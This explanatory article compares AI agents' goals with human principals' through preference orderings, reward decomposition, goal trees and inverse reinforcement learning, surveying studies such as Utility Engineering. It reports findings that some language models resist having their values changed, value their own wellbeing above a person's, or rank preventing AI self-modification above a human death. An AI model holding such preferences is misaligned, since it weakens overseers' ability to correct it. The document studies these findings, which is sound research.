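# Comparing the Goals of AI Agents and Humans by Extracting Them as Preference Orderings, Reward Components and Goal Trees

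## What it means to compare an agent's goals with a person's

Comparing an AI agent's goals with a person's means writing down, in a structured form, what each is trying to achieve, and then looking for differences. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. The comparison draws on economics, which describes goals as rankings of outcomes, and on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in these fields have proposed several ways to write goals down but disagree about which is right, and some doubt that anyone can recover an agent's goals from its behaviour at all.

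### Agents, principals and goals

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They define a goal as a summary of what the agent is trying to achieve. In their example, a driver sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk. Inferring that the person wants to cross is quicker than working out where each leg movement will take them. Whether something counts as an agent depends largely on context, so a robot can be an agent while it is running and a piece of metal once its owner sends it for scrap.

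Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stronger sense of the word when they describe internally represented goals. A system has such goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A thermostat has a goal only in the weak sense, because nothing in it predicts what its signal will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each time the temperature drops, the thermostat sends the same signal, and the room gets colder still. Behaviour alone is usually enough to support a goal in the weak sense, but showing that anything inside the machine corresponds to that goal takes further evidence.

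The principal is the person or group on whose behalf the agent should act. Economists use the word for an employer who delegates work to an employee, for example. An agent can match its principal's goals without having identical desires. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. The robot should favour outcomes in which the person gets coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

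### Rewards, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning gives these ideas a numerical form. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step. The policy is the rule, learned or chosen, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The agent's objective is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points received three steps from now are worth 7.29 today. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ at each step (one in ten when γ = 0.9) of permanently entering a state with no reward.

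The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward, discounted in this way, if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same definition but writes the discount factor as β, which has a different meaning in models of choice.

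### The parcel robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels and has one choice, between a short route and a long one. It gains points for delivery and loses points for breakage and battery use. Its principal cares about the same three things but counts delivery double.

| Expected points | Delivery | Breakage | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, robot | +10 | −6 | −1 | 3 |
| Long route, robot | +7 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
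| Short route, principal | +20 | −6 | −1 | 13 |
| Long route, principal | +14 | −1 | −2 | 11 |

Each total is a Q-value. The robot takes the long route because it scores 4 points and the short route scores 3. The principal wants the short route, which scores 13 points for them, against 11 for the long one.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to a preference between ways of behaving. Multiplying every entry in the robot's rows by ten, or adding five points to both of its totals, would still leave it taking the long route. The entries also mix goals with beliefs. An expected loss of 6 points for breakage could come from a mild penalty and a high chance of dropping the parcel, or from a severe penalty and a low chance. Levine illustrates the danger with a pizza drone that has a friendly goal and a bad map.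 If the map marks a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic.

### Three ways to write a goal down

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from most to least preferred. The robot ranks the long route first, while the principal ranks the short one first. A researcher can infer an ordering from what an agent chooses (its revealed preferences) or ask which outcome it prefers (its stated preferences); *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models, relies mainly on asking. A utility function assigns numbers to the outcomes that reproduce the ordering. If the ranking also covers gambles, the numbers reflect how strong the preferences are too. This works only if the ordering meets certain conditions, such as that the agent can compare any two outcomes and does not rank them in a circle. Korinek and Balwit mention lexicographic preferences, which no utility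 function can capture, as an exception. A principal who would give up any amount of speed for the slightest gain in safety has preferences of this kind.

A reward decomposition writes the reward as a sum of named components and tracks each one separately, as the table does. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain an agent's choice by subtracting the components of one action from those of the other. For the robot, going long instead of short means −3 on delivery, +5 on breakage and −1 on battery, a net gain of 1, because the gain on breakage outweighs the other two losses. For the principal, the same subtraction gives −6, +5 and −1, a net loss of 2. The two orderings show that the robot and the principal disagree, and the decompositions add that they disagree only about delivery.

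In a goal tree, final ends branch into the subgoals that serve them, so the tree records why each thing matters. The parcel robot loses points for using its battery. The tree would show saving battery power as a final end if the designers care about electricity for its own sake, and as a subgoal of delivery if a flat battery matters only because it delays the next parcel. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, in a small artificial environment, an agent that values a means even slightly for its own sake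 can end up with the worst possible result by the person's own measure.

### The comparison in four steps

Whichever structure a researcher picks, the comparison goes through the same four steps.

1. Extract a goal from the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call an agent's values explicit if it can hand over its reward function, and implicit if a tester can only put choices to it or watch it act. Several quite different goals may fit the same behaviour, and the method may return the wrong one.

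2. Extract a goal from the principal. People seldom have a reward function to hand over, and Korinek and Balwit add that they often weigh their subgoals against each other without noticing. The extracted goal may therefore record a person's mistakes, or their beliefs about what leads to what, as things they want.

3. Put both goals in one vocabulary. Brown and colleagues assume that human and robot describe the world by the same list of features and differ only in the weights they attach to them, which for delivery, breakage and battery would be (1, 1, 1) for the parcel robot and (2, 1, 1) for its principal. A learned system's concepts may have no counterpart among the person's, and a forced translation can then hide a difference or invent one.

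4. Measure the difference. The gap between two sets of numbers can be a poor guide to the gap in conduct.

The parcel robot example shows how poorly the size of a difference in weights predicts whether two agents will choose differently. If the principal gives delivery a weight of w, the short route is worth 10w − 7 and the long route 7w − 3, so they are equal at w = 4/3. A principal with a weight of 1.3 chooses the long route, as the robot does, but one with a weight of 1.4 chooses the short route, and so does one with a weight of 20.

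Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so a difference in rewards does not by itself make a robot misaligned. Brown and colleagues therefore define alignment by behaviour. They call a rational robot exactly aligned if every policy that is best by its own reward function is also best by the human's. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere is not exactly aligned, because all policies are equally good by its reward function, including the wrong ones. They also define an approximate version, which tolerates a loss up to some fixed size. Researchers call this loss regret, meaning the reward a party forgoes, by its own reward function, when another objective is pursued instead. The parcel robot's principal has a regret of 2.

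### From goals to choices and back

To infer a goal from behaviour, one has to assume something about how goals produce behaviour. That assumption is the behavioural model. The simplest one has the agent always take the best option, but people do not do this reliably, so researchers usually allow for noise:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in value, and it is the two-option case of the Boltzmann rule, under which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value. The number β is the rationality parameter. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), choice is completely random at β = 0 and approaches picking the best option every time as β goes to infinity. With β = 1, a noisy robot that values the long route one point more than the short one takes it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about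 73% of the time. The principal, who values the short route two points more, would pick it about 88% of the time.

An observer can also use the rule in reverse, to infer the gap in value between the routes from how often the robot takes each one. If the robot takes the long route 73% of the time and β = 1, the long route is worth about one point more, because the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. With β = 2, the same 73% means a gap of about half a point. The frequencies determine only the product of β and the gap, so the observer has to get β from another source. They also don't determine how the gap divides among delivery, breakage and battery.

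Researchers can apply the rule to much more than choices between two labelled options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of alternatives, which may never have been shown to the person. For example, someone who switches a robot off prefers that to letting it carry on. Lining up the shoes at the entrance shows a preference for order over a heap, and a robot that later finds the shoes in order can learn from it. However, the researcher must guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the person's preferences.

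The rule has a more serious problem when applied to people. It implies that they always choose the better option at least half the time, but sometimes a large majority is wrong. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the Linda problem as an example in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. No positive β can explain a majority error as noise, so an observer who trusted the rule would conclude that people value the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues keep the rule but lower β for each comparison that a language model judges likely to reflect a bias, so that it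 counts for less. This correction is only as reliable as the language model's judgments.

### Why good results in training do not settle the matter

Research since 2016 has made it hard to maintain that people could program the correct reward function into an agent if they could characterise it, which is roughly the view of AI that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took that year. On that view, it might seem simpler to write down the reward function, train the agent on it and check that it scores well than to compare the agent's goals with a person's.

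Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still headed for the end of the level.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates this from misspecification, in which the designers give the agent the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain how it can happen even when the designers specify the right goal. Several goals may be consistent with everything an agent does in training and earn the same score. Which one it ends up with depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, including the network's random starting values. Suppose the parcel robot had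 trained only on pairs of routes with equal breakage and equal battery use. It would have made every choice based on delivery alone, and a robot with the principal's weights would have behaved exactly like one without them. Reading the reward function in the designers' code does not help either, since, as Levine notes, an agent often does not adopt its training reward as its own objective.

### Where researchers part ways

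According to Korinek and Balwit, one can work out an agent's actions from its goals and infer its goals from its actions. The main schools of thought disagree about how far goals can be inferred from actions.

Researchers who use preference orderings assume the least about an agent's goals. They ask the agent to choose between pairs of outcomes and record its choices, without needing to explain why it ranks the outcomes as it does. The results can be very regular. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven language models predicted further choices with a mean accuracy of 94%, although the paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a whole reward function from observed behaviour. That function could then predict behaviour in untested situations, but inferring it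 depends heavily on the assumed model of how rewards lead to behaviour.

Advocates of reward decomposition prefer that designers name the components before training and track each one as the agent learns. This approach belongs to explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), which seeks to show people why a trained agent acts as it does, and it assumes that the designers know which components to name. The argument for goal trees starts with the example of Alice, where a weight on vegetables does not show whether she wants them for their own sake or for what they do for her. Sceptics think the problem is more basic than the choice of structure. Levine writes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that more data of the same kind will not narrow these to one.

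Some of these disputes depend on what an extracted goal is for. An engineer who wants to rank candidate reward functions needs a measure of distance between them. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular robot needs an explanation they can follow, in concepts they share with the machine, and above all a goal that still predicts what the robot will do in a building it has never entered.

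## The view that choices reveal a preference ordering

The most direct way to compare an agent's goals with a person's is to ask both to choose between the same pairs of outcomes, turn each one's choices into scores, and see where the scores differ. This doesn't require examining the agent's internals or knowing what reward shaped it in training. Both read the same descriptions, which solves part of the vocabulary problem, though they may still understand the words differently.

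Choosing is also easier than rating. Two people may rank a list identically even though one gives eights and the other never goes above five, and language models struggle to use an absolute scale consistently, as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). Researchers can test the method by holding back some of the choices and checking whether the fitted scores predict them. If they don't, the agent has no stable ranking to compare. The scores can also reveal trade-offs that neither the humans nor the AI agents would state. According to *Utility Engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked directly, but its choices over many pairs imply that it does.

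### What coherence requires

A ranking has to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that is equally happy with an apple and a banana is indifferent, which completeness allows, but an agent with no view on whether justice matters more than mercy violates it. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so its preferences can't form a circle. Numbers can then represent the ranking, but only their order matters, so 2, 1, 0 and 100, 1, 0 describe the same preferences.

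For the numbers to also show how strong the preferences are, the agent must rank gambles too, and its ranking must meet two more conditions. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between the apple and chocolate is as good as the banana. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent meeting all four conditions ranks gambles by their average utility.

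Does such an agent also have a reward function? The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it does. His reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. The four conditions already yield a reward of a sort, namely the change in utility when a step joins the history so far. To compute it, however, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened. For a reward that depends on the latest step alone, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which in terms of utilities comes to this:

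u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here t is a first step, A and B are two ways things could go on from there, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions hold exactly when some reward function and discount reproduce the ranking, and that the reward is then unique apart from its scale. The ranking therefore reveals much more about the reward than the best policy alone does, since infinitely many reward functions share a best policy. But this requires a ranking of every gamble over every history, which no one could collect in full.

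Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. Suppose the parcel robot's principal wants it to alternate between two lifts to spread the wear. After a trip in the left lift the right one is better, and after a trip in the right lift the left one is, so the first step reverses the ranking of what follows. The designer can fix this by adding the last lift used to what the robot observes. A goal with a limit is harder to accommodate. Suppose the principal wants the fastest deliveries that break at most 5% of parcels. A slow route scores 7 for speed and breaks 5%, and a fast one scores 10 and breaks 8%, so the principal prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether the robot takes the original route or a careful one that scores 5 and breaks 1%. The slow mixture scores 6 and breaks 3%, and the fast mixture scores 7.5 and breaks 4.5%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so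 the principal now prefers the fast one. This switch violates independence, so no single reward function can represent the principal's preferences.

Psychologists have shown in experiments since the 1970s that people also violate the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction protects their theorem, but it is less help to a researcher who can observe only people's choices.

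### From choices to scores

Suppose a researcher asks the parcel robot to choose between three outcomes. In A the parcel arrives intact, in B the robot finishes its round on time, and in C the robot stops when someone tells it to. The researcher offers the robot each pair 100 times, and it picks A over B 73 times, A over C 88 times and B over C 73 times.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each outcome one score and predicts choices from the differences between scores, using the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1. To fit it, a computer can start with every score at zero, which predicts 100 wins for each outcome. But A won 161 times, B 100 times and C 39 times, so the computer raises A's score, lowers C's, recalculates the predictions and repeats until the predicted totals match the real ones. The final scores make the robot's answers as probable as the model allows. Adding a constant to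 every score doesn't change the predictions, so the researcher fixes C at 0 and gets 2 for A and 1 for B. A difference of 1 reproduces the 0.73 for A over B, and a difference of 2 reproduces the 0.88 for A over C.

Elo scores, familiar from chess, use the same curve as Bradley-Terry scores but in different units. Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo units, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 347, 174 and 0.

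The Thurstonian model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and that the agent picks whichever outcome comes out higher that time:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the agent picks A 76% of the time. Raising one spread to 3 lowers this to 62%. The model can therefore represent an agent that is erratic about one outcome in particular, whereas Bradley-Terry uses the same noise for every outcome.

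All of these models return scores even when the agent has no ranking. If the robot had picked A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 times out of 100, every outcome would have won 100 times and all three scores would be zero. The cycle would show up only in the predictions, which would be 50% for every pair instead of 73%. Accuracy on held-back choices therefore matters as much as the scores.

### Comparing two rankings

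The robot ranks the outcomes A, B, C. If its principal ranks them A, C, B, the two rankings agree on two of the three pairs. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, which here is 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The two rankings disagree only on whether the robot should stop when told or finish its round, and the principal would care more about that pair than about the other two. In a longer list, the same disagreement would barely affect tau. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, and if two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, tau is 0.998. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the list instead of counting pairs, is just as insensitive to such a swap.

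Trhlik and colleagues had five language models choose between 50 outcomes, either in answer to a direct question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The Spearman correlation between rankings from two different settings averaged 0.96. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, compared with none when it was asked directly. Anyone using this method to decide whether to trust an agent should list the pairs of outcomes where disagreement would be dangerous before collecting answers, and report the result for each pair separately.

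### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known application to AI. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers generally asked about each pair ten times, reversing the order of the outcomes in some of the prompts. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they began with a random selection and then chose pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons. The scores came from a Thurstonian model that they fitted to the answers.

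More capable models gave more decisive and more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models, and a simple linear readout of a model's internal activations could recover much of the same ranking. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In 20 small scenarios, they valued situations by the outcomes likely to follow, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When answering in their own words, for example about which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

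The values themselves drew most of the attention. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, were more averse to coercive power, and were less willing to have their values changed later.

The exchange rates call for more caution than the ranking because a modest error in the scores can double or halve them. The researchers derived the rates by fitting U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives of each kind. If two kinds share the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a. A quotient of 2.3 gives a rate of about ten to one, and a quotient of 1.6 gives about five to one.

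In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the capability analysis on 20 mostly newer models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. On questions from Quora, more capable models again had fewer circles in their choices (a correlation of −0.67). On professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured the first or the second option.

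### Putting people on the other side

Neither of those papers compares a model with real people. In *Utility Engineering*, one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated both a set of US politicians and the members of a citizens' assembly, whose profiles came from census data. Training a small model on the assembly's votes raised its agreement with them from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can move a model's ranking towards a target, but the target here was another model's simulation of people's preferences.

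*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compares GPT-5.1's preferences with those of 23 human experts. GPT-5.1 chose between all pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each, and 99.78% of sampled triples contained no circular preferences. Its preferences largely matched the experts' where the experts agreed with each other and diverged where the experts were split, most of all on emotion. GPT-5.1 favoured emotional responsiveness. Of the 17 experts who considered emotional support, one wanted the AI to provide it directly, eight wanted the AI to notice stress and refer the learner to a human, and eight thought both had a place depending on context. The experts rated 48 general principles from 1 to 9 rather than choosing between scenarios, so some of the apparent differences may come from the format.

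*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design so far. The study showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Always picking the majority's favourite would be enough to produce this result. If 70% of people prefer the first story, a model that picks it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time. The result therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 can predict well what most Americans would choose, but it is weaker evidence that the model shares the preferences of any particular principal.

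### Wording, order and forced choice

Critics doubt that the answers reflect anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the surveys. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when models are allowed to say they are indifferent.

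Mazeika and colleagues have a good explanation for why the order of the options can affect a model's choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. They conclude that a model always picks "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose, and averaging over both orders did make the utilities more predictive. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities also barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question within software logs. Wang and colleagues, however, consider a model incoherent if position bias makes its preferences circular, whatever the cause.

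The answer on order does not answer the objection about forced choice, and arguably strengthens it. If a habit of picking "A" means indifference, some of the forced answers are really ties, and an exchange rate between lives may be based on slight leanings that the model would not express if it could decline to choose. An "indifferent" option is easy to add, and a comparison with a person should include one.

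Trhlik and colleagues argue that the usual robustness checks vary the wrong thing. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare countries, rephrasing the question produced significant changes in 10% of their tests, while changing what the model was writing did so in 37%. Across five models, an average of 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For the median pair, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

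A defender can reply that a model writing a video script writes in the user's voice, and may be choosing what it predicts the user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot tell a change in preferences from a change in what the model predicts the user expects. Either way, someone deciding whether to deploy an agent should ask the questions in the setting where it will work, since it will always be working in some setting. Asking them without a setting is not a neutral substitute, because the resulting rankings were further from the others than those of any setting except Reddit.

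### What models choose and what they do

An agent can state a preference without giving up anything to act on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared stated preferences with those revealed by decisions in medical diagnosis. They asked four models how probable an illness was, then whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used the decisions to infer how heavily each model seemed to weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, and also asked the models to state those weights.

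| Share of decisions matched | Stated costs | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues derived them from the same decisions. But they could adjust only three numbers, and the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is far too large for this advantage to explain, although the gap for Llama is small.

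A similar gap appears in games. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering standard preference questionnaires than when playing strategic games. Questionnaires alone would therefore make the models look more considerate than their play suggested.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no sign that models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. Models were told that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. In *Do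 LLMs have desires*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter conceded that it is hard to realistically tell a model that lives are at stake in an essay task. An author replied that other researchers can try other tasks and build up the evidence.

Some of that evidence favours the preference view. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models working on a task that led to a donation persisted for longer or shorter depending on who would receive it. Wang and colleagues found consistent preferences even though the models had to do the work they picked. One was an aversion to questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Models would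 choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. On present evidence, a ranking is a better guide to what a model will pick, recommend or refuse than to how hard it will work.

### People's preferences are not fixed either

The method assumes that people already have a ranking to compare with the AI's, but people construct some of their preferences when asked. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered two groups the same two health programmes, describing the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as lives lost. Most of the first group chose the safe programme, while most of the second chose the gamble. Autenrieth's experts were more consistent, leaving 87.8% of individual ratings unchanged between rounds, but they reached consensus on two disputed principles after seeing the group's ratings and a more concrete wording. A forced choice would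 also have assigned a preference to the eight experts who thought the right kind of emotional support depended on context.

Researchers need to put several wordings of a question to both the person and the AI agent to tell a disagreement between them from the uncertainty within each. Suppose the parcel robot's principal prefers that the robot stop when told to, rather than finish its round, 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, while the robot prefers this 55% of the time under both. The gap between them is 35 points under the first wording and 5 under the second, and the principal's own answers differ by 30 points. Recording preferences as probabilities, as *Utility Engineering* does, shows wavering as a figure near 50%, but a comparison that uses one wording would still miss this variation. Defenders of the method can fairly say that models should not have to meet a standard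 of stability that people fail, but that does not remove the need for several wordings.

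## The view that a reward function can be inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. IRL relies on what the agent does, while the preference view relies mostly on how it answers questions. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the researcher needs measurements of the agent's behaviour and of what it senses, along with a model of its environment.

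The best argument for using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to compare goals is that a researcher can collect the inputs it needs for a person as well as for a machine. A human courier's routes are as easy to record as a parcel robot's, and the same algorithm can turn both into weights on delivery, breakage and battery use. The person doesn't have to be able to state those weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) note that drivers trade off safe distances, speed, lane changes and much else, and that although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

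The weights also carry over to new situations. With the right weights, a researcher can work out the best route in a building with different corridors, where a list of the routes the robot took in the first building would be no help.

### What a choice reveals

Write D, B and E for the weights that someone puts on the parcel robot's points for delivery, breakage and battery use. The long route is then worth 7D − B − 2E and the short one 10D − 6B − E. If the robot always takes the better route, and it takes the long one, all that follows is this:

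5B ≥ 3D + E

The robot's real weights of 1, 1 and 1 satisfy this. So do weights of 0, 1 and 0, which describe a robot that cares only about breakage, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 0.

Only the ratios between the weights affect choices, so suppose that B is 1 and that D and E aren't negative. D can still be anything up to 1.67 and E anything up to 5. Two more choices narrow these ranges. A fast corridor earns 4 extra points for delivery but loses 3 extra for breakage, and a lift earns 2 extra for delivery but loses 3 extra for battery use.

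| Choice | Robot | Implies | Principal | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short route | Long | 3D + E ≤ 5 | Short | 3D + E ≥ 5 |
| Fast corridor | Takes it | D ≥ 0.75 | Takes it | D ≥ 0.75 |
| Lift | Declines | 2D ≤ 3E | Takes it | 2D ≥ 3E |

The robot's choices now put D between 0.75 and 1.36 and E between 0.5 and 2.75. The region of possible weights is about a sixth of the size that the first choice left. The principal's D must be at least 1.36. A researcher can therefore conclude that the principal cares more about delivery, relative to breakage, than the robot does, without knowing exactly how much either of them cares. (The two regions touch at a single point, where both would be indifferent about the route and the lift.)

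The variety of the choices matters more than their number, since a perfectly consistent robot adds no new information by repeating one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if an agent chooses with a known kind of randomness, its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant.

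### Choosing among the rewards that fit

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Under each of these reward functions, the agent's action in every state must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those from any other action. The value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards that follow it, so each condition is a linear inequality like the parcel robot's.

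A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the agent's actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. If each of the parcel robot's weights has to lie between 0 and 1, the margin of 5B − 3D − E is widest when B is 1 and D and E are 0. Choosing the weights this way would imply that the robot is indifferent to whether the parcel arrives.

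Abbeel and Ng got around the problem by settling for less. They describe each state by a list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the policy's discounted feature total:

μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature totals within ε of the expert's. The mixture therefore earns at most ε less than the expert under any weights of bounded size, including the expert's own.

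Suppose a noisy parcel robot takes the long route 73% of the time and averages 7.81 points on delivery, −2.35 on breakage and −1.73 on battery. A second robot with the same averages would earn the same total whatever the weights were. Matching the averages therefore guarantees equal performance, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far. The performance guarantee is enough for building a robot that drives well, but not for comparing goals.

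Matching the feature totals still leaves many possible mixtures of behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that favours no path beyond what the features require. When actions have certain results, this gives

P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f is the path's feature total and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two paths, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The best weights are those that make the observed paths most probable. To find them, a computer raises a weight when the observed total for its feature is higher than the model predicts, and lowers it when the observed total is lower.

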